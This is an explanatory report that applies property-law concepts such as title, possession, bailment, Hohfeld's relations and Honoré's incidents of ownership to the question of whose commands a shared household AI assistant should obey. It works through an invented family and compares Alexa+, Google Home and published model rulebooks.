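# Using ownership and custody rules to decide whose commands a household AI assistant obeys

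## What is the problem, and why might property law help?

A household AI assistant is an AI system, in a speaker, phone, robot or app, that several people in one home can instruct. Early smart speakers mostly responded to commands. Newer assistants remember conversations and adapt to household routines, and some act on the outside world. Axios' *AI moves into family life* describes a mother whose AI agents shop for groceries and handle legal and financial paperwork. The more an assistant can do, the more it matters whose order it follows when two people in the home want different things.

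A person's command authority is their standing to have the assistant carry out a given kind of order. Property law has long dealt with the related question of who decides about a thing that several people want to use. Its rules on owning, holding, lending and sharing might therefore settle whose order counts. Very little has been written directly on this idea, so where this report applies those rules to assistants, the analysis is its own unless it names a source.

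One invented household supplies the running example. Ana bought the assistant, a kitchen speaker with a phone app, and she is the account holder, meaning that the company that runs it has her name on the registration. Her partner Ben pays the monthly subscription. Dev, who is 15, and Mia, who is 8, live with them. Ruth house-sits when the family travels. Their orders fall into five kinds, and each kind can produce a conflict:

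1. Everyday use. Mia has asked the speaker for a story. Halfway through, Ben asks it for the news.
2. Changing settings. Ana has set the heating to drop at ten every night. Ben works late and tells the assistant to leave it on from now on.
3. Spending or dealing with outsiders. Ruth finds water under the sink and tells the assistant to book a plumber. Before leaving, Ana told it to buy nothing.
4. Disclosing or deleting information. Ben wants to hear what Dev asked the assistant last night. Dev has told it to delete the conversation.
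5. Adding or removing users. After a quarrel, Ana tells the assistant to remove Ben. Ben, who pays for it, tells it to do no such thing.

Similar conflicts happen in real homes. In *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), a study of how connected devices affect relationships, about half of the participants who reported conflicts over their devices attributed them to how the household used and shared the devices. The most common problem was several family members wanting the same device at the same time. For *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues interviewed 21 Taiwanese families about energy use and smart-home devices. One mother asked, "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?"

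### Why "obey the user" gives no answer

"The user" is ambiguous when several people share an assistant. In this household it could mean Ana, whose name is on the account, Ben, whose card pays for the service, or Mia, who is currently speaking. All three readings are natural, and the choice between them determines whom the assistant obeys when their commands conflict.

The assumption of a single user goes deep into how developers build language models. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace it to the chat format, which has one slot for the user, so that a developer who wants two people in a conversation must write both names into the same slot. They trace it also to training, which typically boils human preferences down to one score. Their own formulation of the many-user problem has the assistant choose the action $a$ that maximizes

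$$\sum_i w_i \, U_i(a)$$

where $U_i(a)$ measures how well the action serves person $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that person gets. Hard rules about rank and access to information exclude some actions from the start. For a family the awkward term is $w_i$. Yang and colleagues treat it as an input from outside, and in their test of conflicting instructions they supply the ranking themselves: each simulated user has an authority level from 1 to 10, and a chief executive outranks an engineer. Ana and Ben have no such chart. Without an explicit rule for settling conflicts, the paper warns, a model may side with whoever words the demand most assertively.

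Obeying whoever is speaking does not solve this problem. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that helping the current speaker becomes the wrong goal once an agent acts for one person among others, and that the agent should stay loyal to its principal, the person whose instructions it acts on. That is good advice when a salesman tries to persuade the assistant, but it doesn't help when Ana and Ben are quarrelling over which of them is the principal.

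The assistant could also ask the residents to settle the conflict themselves. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for home robots, requires a robot to handle a conflict between two residents instead of carrying out one side's request. In its example, one person has asked for the scissors, another picks up the only pair, and the robot points out that the first person asked for them. That is probably enough for scissors, but it is less useful when Ana is on a plane and Ruth is standing in water.

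Control tends to go to whoever set up the devices, often through the account. A mother in the study by Hong and colleagues could change the air-conditioning schedule only through her husband's phone, because he had brought the devices into the home. A father in another family sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife could not turn on the lights by voice in the morning, and she thought the assistant was broken. So homes already have rules, in the sense that someone's configuration decides who can give commands, but some residents don't know what those rules are.

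### Why property rules are a candidate

People know a good deal of property law without studying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) says that even young children understand that a pen belongs to someone and that others must not take it without consent. The psychological evidence mostly agrees. *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2018) reports earlier findings that three-year-olds infer that a toy belongs to the person who gives others permission to play with it. Its own experiment with Chinese preschoolers found that three-year-olds knew that stealing a toy does not make it yours, but that children did not properly understand gifts until four, or lost and abandoned things until five. So Mia, who is eight, can follow an argument about who owns the speaker.

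Adults extend some of this to machines that act. Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, gave 746 US residents stories in which animals, robots or similar property did harm or good. Participants blamed the owner at least as much as the property for bad outcomes, but gave the owner much less of the credit for good ones. If Ana will be blamed for what the assistant does, she can give Ben that as a reason for wanting the last word, though judging who is to blame is different from judging whose commands the assistant should obey.

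This familiarity has a limit, because people may know what follows from owning a thing and still not know whether a particular device is shared. In *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes* (2020), a survey using short scenarios, respondents were unsure how far a voice assistant in a home with three housemates was a shared device. 54.3% agreed with allowing its use and 33.3% were uncertain. Many of them considered whether it was in a shared or a private room.

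Property rules also depend on facts that outsiders can often check. In *Toward an economic theory of property in information*, the legal scholar Henry Smith gives the example of a parking lot. Anyone can walk through it without wronging the car owners, as long as they take no car that isn't theirs. They don't need to know who owns each car or what the owner does with it. Smith explains that property draws a boundary around a thing and lets the owner control access to it, so other people don't need to find out more. A household assistant is in the position of the car, and it needs information that the passer-by doesn't. To obey the right person, it has to know who its owner is. Receipts, registrations and account records may supply that information, though checking them takes effort and they are sometimes wrong.

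The third attraction is that property rules settle disputes without comparing everyone's wishes. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the transference of property by consent*, held that a person's fitness for a thing "ought never to enter into consideration" when a society distributes property, because people need rules that are more general and less open to doubt. An assistant that followed Hume would not have to estimate how badly Mia wants the end of her story. Hume acknowledged that such rules depend very much on chance and often go against what people want and need. Ana may be the buyer only because she was near the shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a steel factory's owner, who may close it in her own interest however much the closure harms her workers and the town.

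Families might reply that they don't live like this. The mother who asked whom the device should listen to added that the family first has to agree on when to use the air conditioning and what temperature is comfortable, and that someone always has to compromise. She is right, and the assistant should follow any agreement the household has reached. Property rules are a candidate for cases where there is no agreement or it has broken down.

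### The property terms, with a car as the example

Suppose Ana alone owns the family car. She has title, the legal claim to own a thing no matter who is holding it. The car is still hers when it is parked at Ben's office.

Possession is physical control of a thing together with the intention to control it. When Ben takes the car to work for the day, he possesses it and Ana does not, though she still has title. Common-law countries treat possession as a property right in itself, which the possessor can enforce against anyone without a better right. Civil-law countries tend to treat it as a fact that the law protects.

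Custody is less than possession: a person with custody holds a thing under someone else's direction. If Dev is learning to drive and Ana sits beside him telling him where to turn, he has his hands on the wheel but only custody of the car. (Custody of a child is a separate subject and goes by the name "parental custody" throughout.)

In a bailment, one person gives another possession of a thing for a purpose but keeps ownership of it. If Ana lends Ruth her car for a two-week house-sit, Ana is the bailor and Ruth is the bailee, and Ruth must return the car when the two weeks are up.

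Co-owners own the same thing at the same time, each with a share in the whole, so if Ana and Ben co-own a car, neither owns a particular part of it. Whether one of them can transfer the car alone can depend on a single word in the registration. According to the California DMV's *Transfers*, both must sign if their names are joined by "and", but one signature is enough if they are joined by "or". The statute behind the second rule, section 4150.5 of the California Vehicle Code in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), treats each co-owner as having given the other an absolute right to dispose of the car. These rules don't settle who gets to use the car on Saturday morning, and a household assistant will face questions like that far more often than sales.

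The bundle-of-rights view treats ownership as a set of separate rights that different people can hold. A lender may have the right to seize the car if Ana misses her payments, Ruth may have the right to hold it for two weeks, and Ana keeps the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* sets out the best-known list of what the bundle normally contains, eleven items that the legal scholar A. M. Honoré drew up in 1961. One of them, the right to manage, covers deciding who may use a thing and how. This is the item closest to command authority, but whether it extends to a thing that takes orders depends on one's theory of ownership. The bundle view suits assistants in one way, since the five kinds of command could belong to different people. Critics, including Smith, think ownership is more than a collection of separate rights.

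### Hohfeld's four relations

"Ana has a right to the assistant" could mean several things, and arguments about who may command it go wrong when people switch between those meanings. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld separated them in the 1910s. The table follows the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), which uses "privilege" for what this reference calls "liberty".

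| Relation | Definition | Ana's car |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A has a claim on B if B owes A a duty to do something, or to refrain from it | Strangers owe Ana a duty not to take the car |
| Liberty | A has a liberty to do something if A has no duty not to do it | Ana may drive the car |
| Power | A has a power if A can change A's own or someone else's claims, duties and so on | By lending the car to Ruth, Ana gives Ruth a liberty to drive it |
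| Immunity | B has an immunity against A if A cannot change B's position in this way | Ben cannot sign away Ana's claim to the car |

Giving orders belongs in the third row. In the encyclopedia's example, a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, which gives the sailor a duty to do something he was previously free not to do. An admiral who relieves the captain of command exercises a power over the captain's power. Adding or removing users resembles the admiral's act, while the other four kinds of command resemble the captain's order. This is one reason to expect the quarrel over removing Ben to be harder than the one over the news.

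Mia may have a liberty to talk to the speaker, since nobody has forbidden it, but still lack the power to make her order count against Ben's. Power in this sense is also different from the practical ability to get a response. In one of the Taiwanese homes, Google's assistant understood eight-year-old Henry best and his mother worst, so she asked him to repeat her commands when it did not respond. Henry could get the lights to turn on, but this did not give him authority over them. Dev's request to delete his conversation suggests he may have an immunity, which would limit what Ana and Ben can authorize the assistant to reveal, however clear their title is.

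Hohfeld's relations, such as duties and powers, hold between people, and an assistant is not a person. They can still describe how an order affects the other people in the house. If Ana has the power to set the heating schedule and uses it, Ben loses the liberty to override it, and the assistant should act in line with that change. This applies whether or not an AI system can owe anyone a duty.

### A test for property rules

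A property rule succeeds, for a given kind of command, if it

1. names one person or one procedure,
2. uses facts the assistant can learn, and
3. gives a result that someone can defend to the people it affects.

A procedure meets the first condition as long as it always produces a result. "Do nothing until both owners agree" qualifies because doing nothing is a result, but "the owners decide" produces none when two owners disagree.

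The second condition excludes more cases than it seems to. Suppose Ana gave the speaker to Ben for his birthday but left her name on the account. Ben became the owner when she handed it over, intending it as a gift, but the records that the assistant can read still name Ana.

On the third, a defensible result needs a reason that the loser can hear and dispute, even if the result doesn't please them. "Her phone was the one that set it up" is a poor reason. Yang and colleagues recommend something close to this at the end of a paper about testing models. They write that authority should come from explicit and auditable policy, giving ownership, delegation and consent as examples, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decision. Their recommendation does not settle what happens when Ana owns the assistant and Ben does not consent.

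Suppose that Ana is the sole owner and the assistant follows the simplest property rule, that the owner's order wins. This rule doesn't settle the conflict between Mia's story and Ben's news, because neither of them owns the speaker. In the plumber case, Ana's standing order to buy nothing wins, and the assistant knows that order, but the kitchen floods, which Ana herself would not defend. On the removal of Ben, Ana's order wins again, and the assistant can probably learn the facts it needs to apply the rule. The dispute is then about the third condition, where Ben will point to a year of subscription payments. A rule can therefore work for one kind of command and fail for another. The conditions can also conflict, since a rule that ignores everyone's needs is easier for a machine to apply but harder to justify to someone whose kitchen is flooding.

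## Whom do household assistants obey now?

The companies that sell household assistants chose a rule that has little to do with ownership, and neither Amazon nor Google asks for proof of purchase. The commands a person can give depend on which account the device runs under and on the role an account holder has given that person.

### Alexa+: one account, several profiles

On Alexa+, the generative-AI version of Amazon's assistant, authority starts with whoever signed in to set up the speaker. Some customers get Alexa+ by buying a device, and under Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements* that access belongs to the account that registered the device. If Ana pays for the speaker and Ben sets it up with his own login, Ben gets the access. Amazon calls a person in Ben's position the "account owner", but this reference keeps the term "account holder" because Ana would still own the speaker.

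Other adults join by invitation from the account holder. According to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*, an invited adult gets their own profile, without the account holder's password. They can use the Alexa app, manage the speaker and the connected lights or heating, and manage shared features, including purchases by voice. They can't switch to someone else's profile in the app or reach Amazon's other apps and services. An adult can create a profile for a child, but a child's profile can't receive an invitation.

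Suppose Ana, the account holder, has invited Ben, and both can now manage the heating. Amazon's list of permissions has no rule for two people who use the same permission in opposite ways. If Ana sets the heating to drop at ten o'clock, presumably that setting lasts until Ben cancels it, and his change lasts until she notices and reverses it.

Purchases have more safeguards. The app can turn off voice purchasing for everyone, require a four-digit code, or accept orders only from chosen people whose voices Alexa recognizes. According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, the voice restriction doesn't cover Kindle books, Prime videos or Amazon Pay transactions, among other things. Invited adults can also manage voice purchasing, so if Ana limited it to her own voice, Ben could, by Amazon's description, lift the limit.

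People can now use voice commands to pay for more than groceries. *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Amazon introduced a wallet for instant voice checkout on bookings in July 2026. Ruth, standing in ankle-deep water, would want to know whether the limit on recognized voices covers bookings as well as groceries.

Couples who each have an Amazon account can link them in an Amazon Family, a group for sharing benefits. The group still has one organizer, who invites and removes members and manages the shared settings. Amazon tells customers that when they add another adult's account, they authorize the use of their own payment methods and their photos become viewable on Echo devices with screens.

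Alexa+ can't switch between the linked accounts on a device. Amazon therefore suggests that every adult upgrade their own account, or that the family put all its devices under one. The second option requires resetting each device to factory settings and registering it again under a "primary" account. Amazon recommends choosing the account that already has the most devices and routines, because this saves work later. This is sensible technical advice, but a family that follows it gives the most control to the person who already had the most, possibly without discussing it.

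Ben's monthly payment changes none of this, because Amazon attaches roles to accounts and profiles. A Prime membership brings Alexa+ to the whole household, and a customer without Prime can subscribe separately. In either case, Ben may pay for the service without being the account holder.

### Google Home: Admins and Members

Google Home, the app for controlling Google's speakers and connected devices, has explicit roles. Someone creates a "home" in the app and invites the others, giving each person either Admin or Member access. Admins can turn two further permissions, Settings and Activity, on or off for each Member.

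| Action | Admin | Member |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control of devices | Yes | Yes |
| Changing device settings, automations or the home address | Yes | Only with Settings |
| Checking camera, lock or presence history | Yes | Only with Activity |
| Adding or removing devices, linking a subscription | Yes | No |
| Adding or removing people, deleting the home | Yes | No |

Accounts for young children start as Members with both permissions off.

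This comes closer than Alexa+ to separating the five kinds of command. It puts everyday use, changing settings, managing users and part of disclosure on separate rows. In Hohfeld's terms, an Admin has the admiral's kind of power, and a Member has at most the captain's.

Google advises giving Admin access to trusted partners and to people who help manage the home. If Ana follows that advice, she and Ben will have equal powers, and each will be able to remove the other. Google's list of Admin powers includes "Add and remove other people, including you". If they quarrel, whoever opens the app first can remove the other, who then gets a notification. The outcome is definite, but it is hard to think of a reason Ana could give Ben for it other than that she was quicker.

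If Ana makes Ben a Member instead, he can't remove anyone, so they can't race to remove each other. He also can't link the subscription he pays for, or change the heating schedule unless Ana turns on Settings for him. Settings covers all the automations and the settings of every device in the home, including devices added later, so Ana can't let Ben leave the heating on without also letting him turn the cameras off.

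When someone leaves or is removed from a home in Google's software, what happens to each device depends on who set it up and what type of device it is. If Ben removes himself, the others lose access to the thermostats, locks and cameras he set up, but the speakers stay available. If Ana removes him, the speakers he set up should also stay, no longer linked to him. Ben may own a speaker that he can no longer manage in the app, and the app will have no record that it is his.

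### When the assistant doesn't recognize the voice

Roles in an app help the assistant only if it can tell who is talking. Google's tool for this is Voice Match, which compares a speaker's voice with stored voice models. The older Google Assistant treats a speaker whose voice has no match as a guest. It still answers guests but withholds personal results, such as the contents of someone's calendar or email.

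For entertainment, it goes further and uses another person's account. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, a guest's music requests play from the default service of the first person who set up Voice Match, and YouTube videos play from that person's YouTube account. Google identifies that person as the user who set up the device and linked their voice. So if Ana did the set-up, the music Ruth asks for will play through Ana's account. Ana wasn't asked to share it, though she probably won't mind much.

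Personal results are a more serious matter, and their protection depends on the Voice Match setting. When it is on, the assistant won't read Ana's personal results to a voice it doesn't recognize as hers. According to Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays*, if someone turns Voice Match off and then turns personal results back on, anyone can get them. A household can switch between these arrangements with a few taps, and the speaker looks the same afterwards.

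Gemini for Home, which is replacing Google Assistant on these devices, still distinguishes guests and adds choices for the people in charge. By default, it filters responses to guests on sensitive topics. "Household managers" decide whether people without Voice Match, including guests and children, may search the cameras' history by voice. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, switching to Gemini takes effect for everyone in the home and the home can't go back to Google Assistant, so one resident can make a permanent choice for the others.

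All these rules concern what a recognized or unrecognized person may get. None of them ranks Ben's request for the news against Mia's request for a story. Even an assistant that recognizes both voices perfectly has no instruction about which person to prefer.

Updates since the summer of 2026 have mostly changed what the assistants can do. According to *Google Home App Gets One of the Biggest Updates We've Seen* (Kellen, 2026), Google's October release improved camera feeds, icons, and the handling of music, timers and volume. The second November update brought faster responses and more expressive bedtime stories that listeners can steer as they go, and better stories will probably give Mia more reason to object when Ben interrupts. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and more* (Keverenge, 2026) reports no change to household roles in that update, and notes that Google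 Assistant will leave smart-home devices in August 2027. In October, Amazon launched new speakers, one with a camera that can recognize a cereal box and help reorder it (Amazon, 2026).

### The rules for the models underneath

Household assistants run on language models, and some developers publish the rules they train their models to follow. Those rules might have filled the gaps left by the apps' account settings. Two of the best-known sets are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Neither governs Google's Gemini, but a company could build a household assistant on either developer's models.

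*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Claude's principals from third parties, whose interests count but whose instructions don't. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to those products. Anthropic generally gets the most trust, then operators, then users. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on who they are.

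If Claude runs in the kitchen speaker, the speaker's maker is the operator, and Ana, Ben, Dev, Mia and Ruth are all users. The ranking can therefore settle a conflict between the maker and the family, but not one within the family. The constitution does allow an operator to tell Claude how to prioritize users with different authority, so that one might be in charge of a project's design and another of its resources. Household rules could work this way, but the maker would still have to decide whose commands take priority, and so far makers have decided this by account and role.

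The constitution comes closer to the problem where it says Claude should respect the user's right to make decisions about matters "within their own life and purview". Dev's conversation last night is plausibly within his purview, but the kitchen heating is within everyone's. The phrase assumes some way of deciding whose purview a matter falls within, which the constitution doesn't provide. Property law is one way to decide this, which is a reason to take it seriously as a supplement to rules like these.

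Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they acknowledge that clear rules are more transparent and predictable and make the model harder to manipulate, while judgment copes better with unforeseen cases. They think rules make most sense in certain situations, including those where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate. A household quarrel fits that description. If the assistant will weigh whatever Ana and Ben tell it about who deserves to decide, both have a motive to exaggerate, and the better talker has an advantage. But a rigid rule would let the kitchen flood in the case of the burst pipe. The constitution's reasons therefore favor a fixed rule for the removal of Ben and judgment for Ruth's plumber.

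OpenAI orders instructions more formally. Its *Model Spec* (2025) contains a "chain of command" for reconciling multiple instructions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the chain includes the Spec itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Higher levels prevail over lower ones. In the October 2025 edition, which OpenAI has since revised, a later message also supersedes an earlier one at the same level.

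The rule that later messages override earlier ones is right for a single user, since people change their minds. Its effect on a family is this reference's own inference, which assumes that everyone's orders reach the model as user messages in one conversation. The rule then wrongly treats a second person's order as the first person's change of mind, so the last speaker wins. Ben gets his news and Mia loses her story. Ruth gets her plumber despite Ana's instruction to buy nothing, which is the right result, but a house guest who wanted a pizza could override Ana in the same way. In the quarrel over removing Ben, the result would flip each time one of them spoke.

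### What households want and what they do

People want finer control over who can use their devices than the available roles allow. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) surveyed 425 people about who should be able to use which functions of smart-home devices. The answers varied sharply between relationships, such as spouse, teenager, babysitter and neighbor, and between functions of a single device. Some respondents also wanted access to depend on conditions such as the time of day or the person's location. The researchers concluded that access control should apply to capabilities, the particular actions a device can perform, rather than to whole devices.

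That survey predates assistants that book plumbers, but its main finding still holds up when compared with Google's Settings permission, which takes the opposite approach and covers every device at once. The finding also supports treating the five kinds of command separately. A manufacturer can learn from such a survey what access people would give to others, but not how to settle a dispute between equals. Ana's views on Ben's access and Ben's views on Ana's could both be typical and still conflict.

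In practice, one person tends to hold most of the control. Geeng and Roesner's *Who's In Control?* (2019) used interviews and repeated short questionnaires with 18 participants to study how people in shared homes dealt with their devices. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. The sample was small, and a study of early smart homes probably attracted enthusiasts. But the Taiwanese interviews by Hong and colleagues, published in 2026, found the same thing in at least some ordinary families. The pattern seems to have persisted through seven years of better software, and the account structures described above may partly explain why.

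There is a decent argument for letting the installer control settings. Somebody has to be first, and the installer is usually the one the others call when the lights stop responding. It would be odd to give that person the chores without any authority. The argument is weaker for other kinds of command, since nobody needs to read Ben's history or remove him from the home to keep the lights working. Yet on Google Home, an Admin who can repair an automation can also check the whole household's activity and remove the other residents.

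### Two homes with the same receipts

Two copies of the household could differ only in whether Ana or Ben set up the speaker while the other was out. The same five people live in both, and in both Ana bought the speaker and Ben pays the subscription.

With Alexa+, Ana is the account holder in the first home and Ben is in the second. The account holder can invite the other partner, who then gains wide powers over the devices but not the account. With Google Home, whoever creates the home decides whether the other becomes an Admin or a Member. Guests' music comes from Ana's account in the first kitchen and from Ben's in the second. Yet the two homes don't differ in who owns what or who paid, and the partners never agreed that one of them should have more say.

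The set-up rule does well on one of the three conditions for a successful rule, and that condition may be the hardest for property law to meet. The assistant can read the facts it needs because the company's own records contain them. The rule does less well at naming one person, since two Admins, or an account holder and an invited adult, can hold the same power and use it against each other. It is weakest on the third condition. If Ana claims that she owns the speaker, or that Ben once agreed to let her run it, he can dispute the claim with evidence. But if the reason is that she was at home when the parcel arrived, he can accept that and still see no reason why he should lose access to an assistant he pays for.

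## Does owning an assistant give the right to command it?

Buying the assistant gives Ana a better argument for commanding it than having been at home when the parcel arrived. She can argue that it belongs to her and that people decide what happens to their own things. Most people accept this reasoning for cars and kettles, but it works less well here, partly because "the assistant" refers to several things and Ana owns only one of them.

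### What Ana bought

Suppose the kitchen speaker is an Amazon Echo that Ana ordered from Amazon in the United States. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), title to a physical item passes to the buyer when Amazon delivers it to the carrier, so Ana owned the speaker before it reached her. She can lend, sell, store or destroy it.

Ana doesn't own the software that runs on the device. Amazon and its suppliers do, and customers get a limited license that they can't transfer. Ana may not modify the software, and Amazon may update it without notice. Amazon (2024) adds in its separate device terms that a customer who doesn't accept them may not use the device but may return it.

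The account is a contract. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), a customer who uses Alexa accepts the terms for everyone else who uses it under the same account. Ana has therefore agreed to them for Ben, Dev, Mia and apparently Ruth, though a court might see it differently. Amazon may end her access at its discretion, and without notice unless the law requires it.

The subscription serves the account too, although Ben pays for it. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members* (2025), in an update from February 2026, gives the price without a Prime membership as $19.99 a month, or about $240 a year, which may well be more than Ana paid for the speaker. If Ana's card fails on some other purchase, Amazon's conditions allow it to charge any other valid payment method on the account, which could be Ben's card. In return, Ben gets the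 ability to stop paying. That might end the service for everyone, including him, but it doesn't give the assistant an order.

The language model runs in the cloud. Amazon forbids customers to extract the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). It may change, suspend or discontinue Alexa at any time without notice, and it can also rewrite the agreement. ConductAtlas' *amazon conditions of use*, which tracks versions of the document, records that in September 2026 Amazon replaced court proceedings with binding arbitration for disputes about its services.

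| Layer | Who holds it in Ana's home | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Ana | Move it, unplug it, lend it, sell it |
| Software | Amazon and its suppliers own it; Ana has a license | Amazon updates it; Ana uses it on Amazon's terms |
| Account | Ana, under a contract that Amazon can end | Invite people and manage shared features |
| Subscription | Ana's account, with Ben's money | Ben can stop paying |
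| Model | Amazon and its suppliers | Change it or withdraw it |

The names in the middle column could easily be different. If Ben had registered the speaker, he would hold the license and the account while Ana kept the title. If Ana gave Ben the speaker for his birthday, he would hold the title and she would keep the license and the account, because the license doesn't transfer with the speaker. So a rule that the assistant obeys "its owner" is incomplete until somebody chooses which layer of ownership counts.

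A family could hold more of the layers by running a model on a computer at home. Where the software runs matters even for an AI system that nobody has claimed, according to Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*. If it runs on a server that one person uses exclusively, Fagan would give it to that person through accession, the doctrine that assigns a thing to the owner of what it is attached to. If it runs in the cloud, Fagan would generally give it to whoever first gains access and takes control. But Fagan addresses who owns an AI system, not whom it should obey. If Ana ran the model on a computer in her hall closet, Amazon would matter less, but Ben would still have all the same objections.

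### The eleven incidents of ownership

Chambers, writing on Canadian law in *Ownership and Possession*, quotes Honoré's list of the eleven "standard incidents" of ownership, the features that most legal systems attach to it. An owner has the right to possess the thing, use it, manage it, take income from it, and control its capital, which includes selling or destroying it. The owner is also protected against others taking it, can pass it on to successors, and owns it indefinitely. Two incidents are burdens: the owner must not use the thing harmfully, and creditors can take it for the owner's debts. The eleventh, residuarity, means that when a lesser interest such as a loan ends, the rights it covered return to the owner.

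Of these, the right to manage is closest to command authority. In Hohfeld's terms, it consists largely of powers to decide who may use the thing and how.

Using most things is separate from managing them. Ruth can drive the car for two weeks without gaining any way to decide who drives it next. But people use an assistant by giving it orders, and some orders decide who may give orders afterwards. If Ana lets Ben talk to the speaker, she has permitted him to use it. Whether she has also let him manage it depends on which orders the software accepts from him. The table below maps the incidents onto the five kinds of command; the mapping is this reference's own.

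| Kind of command | Nearest incident | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | Use | Ana may use the speaker. Her right doesn't rank Ben against Mia, who both use it with her permission |
| Changing settings | Management | It covers the speaker's own settings. The heating is another thing and may have another owner |
| Spending or dealing with outsiders | None | Income and capital concern the value of the speaker, and the money on Ben's card isn't part of that |
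| Disclosing or deleting information | Management or capital, if the speaker's owner also owned the information | Doubtful, because nobody buys Dev's future questions along with a speaker |
| Adding or removing users | Management and possession | The closest fit, as far as the speaker goes. The service still depends on the account |

The remaining incidents of ownership apply differently to the speaker and the service. Ana's title to the speaker has no end date, and she can leave it to Mia in her will. Her access to Alexa lasts only as long as Amazon allows, and she can't transfer the license to Mia or anyone else. She holds all eleven incidents in the speaker but very few in Alexa.

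Chambers also warns that when two people dispute a thing, a common-law court mostly asks which of them has the better right to possess it, and that "owner" of goods means little more than the person with the best such right. That test can settle who gets to keep a smart speaker, but it wasn't designed to decide whose commands the speaker obeys while it is in use at home.

### Ben's orders under three theories

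Legal scholars disagree about what unites the incidents of ownership, and the disagreement affects Ben. He has asked the assistant for the news, told it to leave the heating on, and told it not to remove him. Suppose for now that Ana is the sole owner in every sense that matters within the family, and that the manufacturer would build whatever rule a theory recommended.

On the bundle view, Ana's ownership doesn't by itself settle whether the assistant should obey any of the three orders, because the rights in the bundle can belong to different people. She could keep the power to add users and give Ben the power over the heating, and his heating order would then stand even if she objected. *Standard Jural Relations of Ownership*, a recent attempt to combine Hohfeld with Honoré, describes the bundle as containing privileges, powers and immunities as well as claims. So Ana could also grant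 Ben an immunity against removal, and then she couldn't remove him on her own.

Dividing ownership can even make a right disappear, as Grey (1980) argued in *The Disintegration of Property*. Grey's example is a trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The original owner of a piece of land was free to leave it idle. Once it is in trust, nobody has that freedom, because the trustee has to look after the beneficiary's interests and the beneficiary doesn't run the land. A family might similarly want to set up the assistant, if the software allowed it, so that no one, including Ana, could play back another person's conversations.

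The trouble with the bundle is that someone has to assign the rights. *Property as the Law of Things* (Smith, 2012) accepts the bundle as a precise way of describing who can do what to whom, but denies that it is a theory of property, because it puts no limits on what a bundle may contain. Smith writes that a version that accommodates any arrangement "explains everything and so explains nothing." In a household, the bundle can record that Ben controls the heating once the family has agreed on it. If they haven't agreed, whoever assigns the rights is already exercising the right to manage.

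Smith also argues that no legal system builds up property relations one small piece at a time, because people would have to learn and keep track of too many. With five people and five kinds of command, Ana would have to settle 25 permissions, even without separate rules for the lights and the locks. A computer can easily store 25 permissions, or 2,500, so part of Smith's argument is weaker here. But the family still has to decide on each one, and the survey by He, Golla and colleagues found that people do want distinctions this fine.

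Smith and Thomas Merrill put exclusion at the center of ownership instead. On Smith's account, people care about using things, and the right to keep others out is a simple way to serve that interest because the law can protect a wide range of uses without listing them. A crude rule can have a sophisticated justification, just as someone with a very complex theory of traffic patterns, in Smith's example, might still recommend that everyone stop at a red light even when no car is coming.

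Under exclusion, Ana may remove Ben as a user, and his orders then carry no authority. A neighbor who shouts an order through the open window has no authority either. But as long as Ben is a permitted user, exclusion doesn't settle disputes over the news or the heating. Smith fills such gaps with "governance" rules, which specify particular uses for particular people. Nearly everybody who talks to a household assistant is already a permitted user, so a family would need governance rules, rather than the exclusion at the core of Smith's theory, to settle almost all of its conflicts.

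Ana could still influence the heating indirectly by telling Ben to leave the schedule alone or lose his access. He would probably comply, which gives her bargaining power over the heating but not a right to decide it.

### The owner's agenda

Katz (2008), in *Exclusion and Exclusivity in Property Law*, argues that exclusion theorists confuse two meanings of "exclusive". A right may be exclusive because it keeps other people out, or because its holder has a position that nobody else shares, as a judge does in a courtroom full of people. Katz takes ownership to be exclusive in the second way. The owner alone sets the agenda for the thing, and others may use it, and even make decisions about it, as long as they act consistently with that agenda.

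The examples show people sharing things in an orderly way. A jeweler may alter a customer's ring while repairing it. Under a Scandinavian custom, anyone may walk across rural land, pick mushrooms and stay the night, but must keep away from the house and off freshly plowed fields. The landowner can't send hikers away, but she can control where they walk by choosing which fields to plow. When an owner hasn't announced an agenda, custom and the law supply a normal one. For example, anyone may ring a doorbell in the afternoon to mention that a car's lights are on, but ringing it at midnight requires a clear emergency.

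Katz's theory describes a kitchen speaker better than exclusion does. Ana put the speaker where everyone could use it, so Ben may ask it for the news without checking with her first. But Mia's story fits Ana's agenda equally well, and the theory can't rank two uses that the owner would be happy with.

Whether Ben's heating order fits Ana's purpose depends on why she chose ten o'clock. If she wanted to cut the gas bill, his order defeats her purpose. If she chose it because everybody is usually in bed by then, keeping the house warm while Ben works late fits her purpose well enough. The assistant would have to know her reason, and people don't normally explain their thermostat settings. A conversational assistant could ask when she sets the schedule, which would be an easy improvement whether or not one accepts Katz's view.

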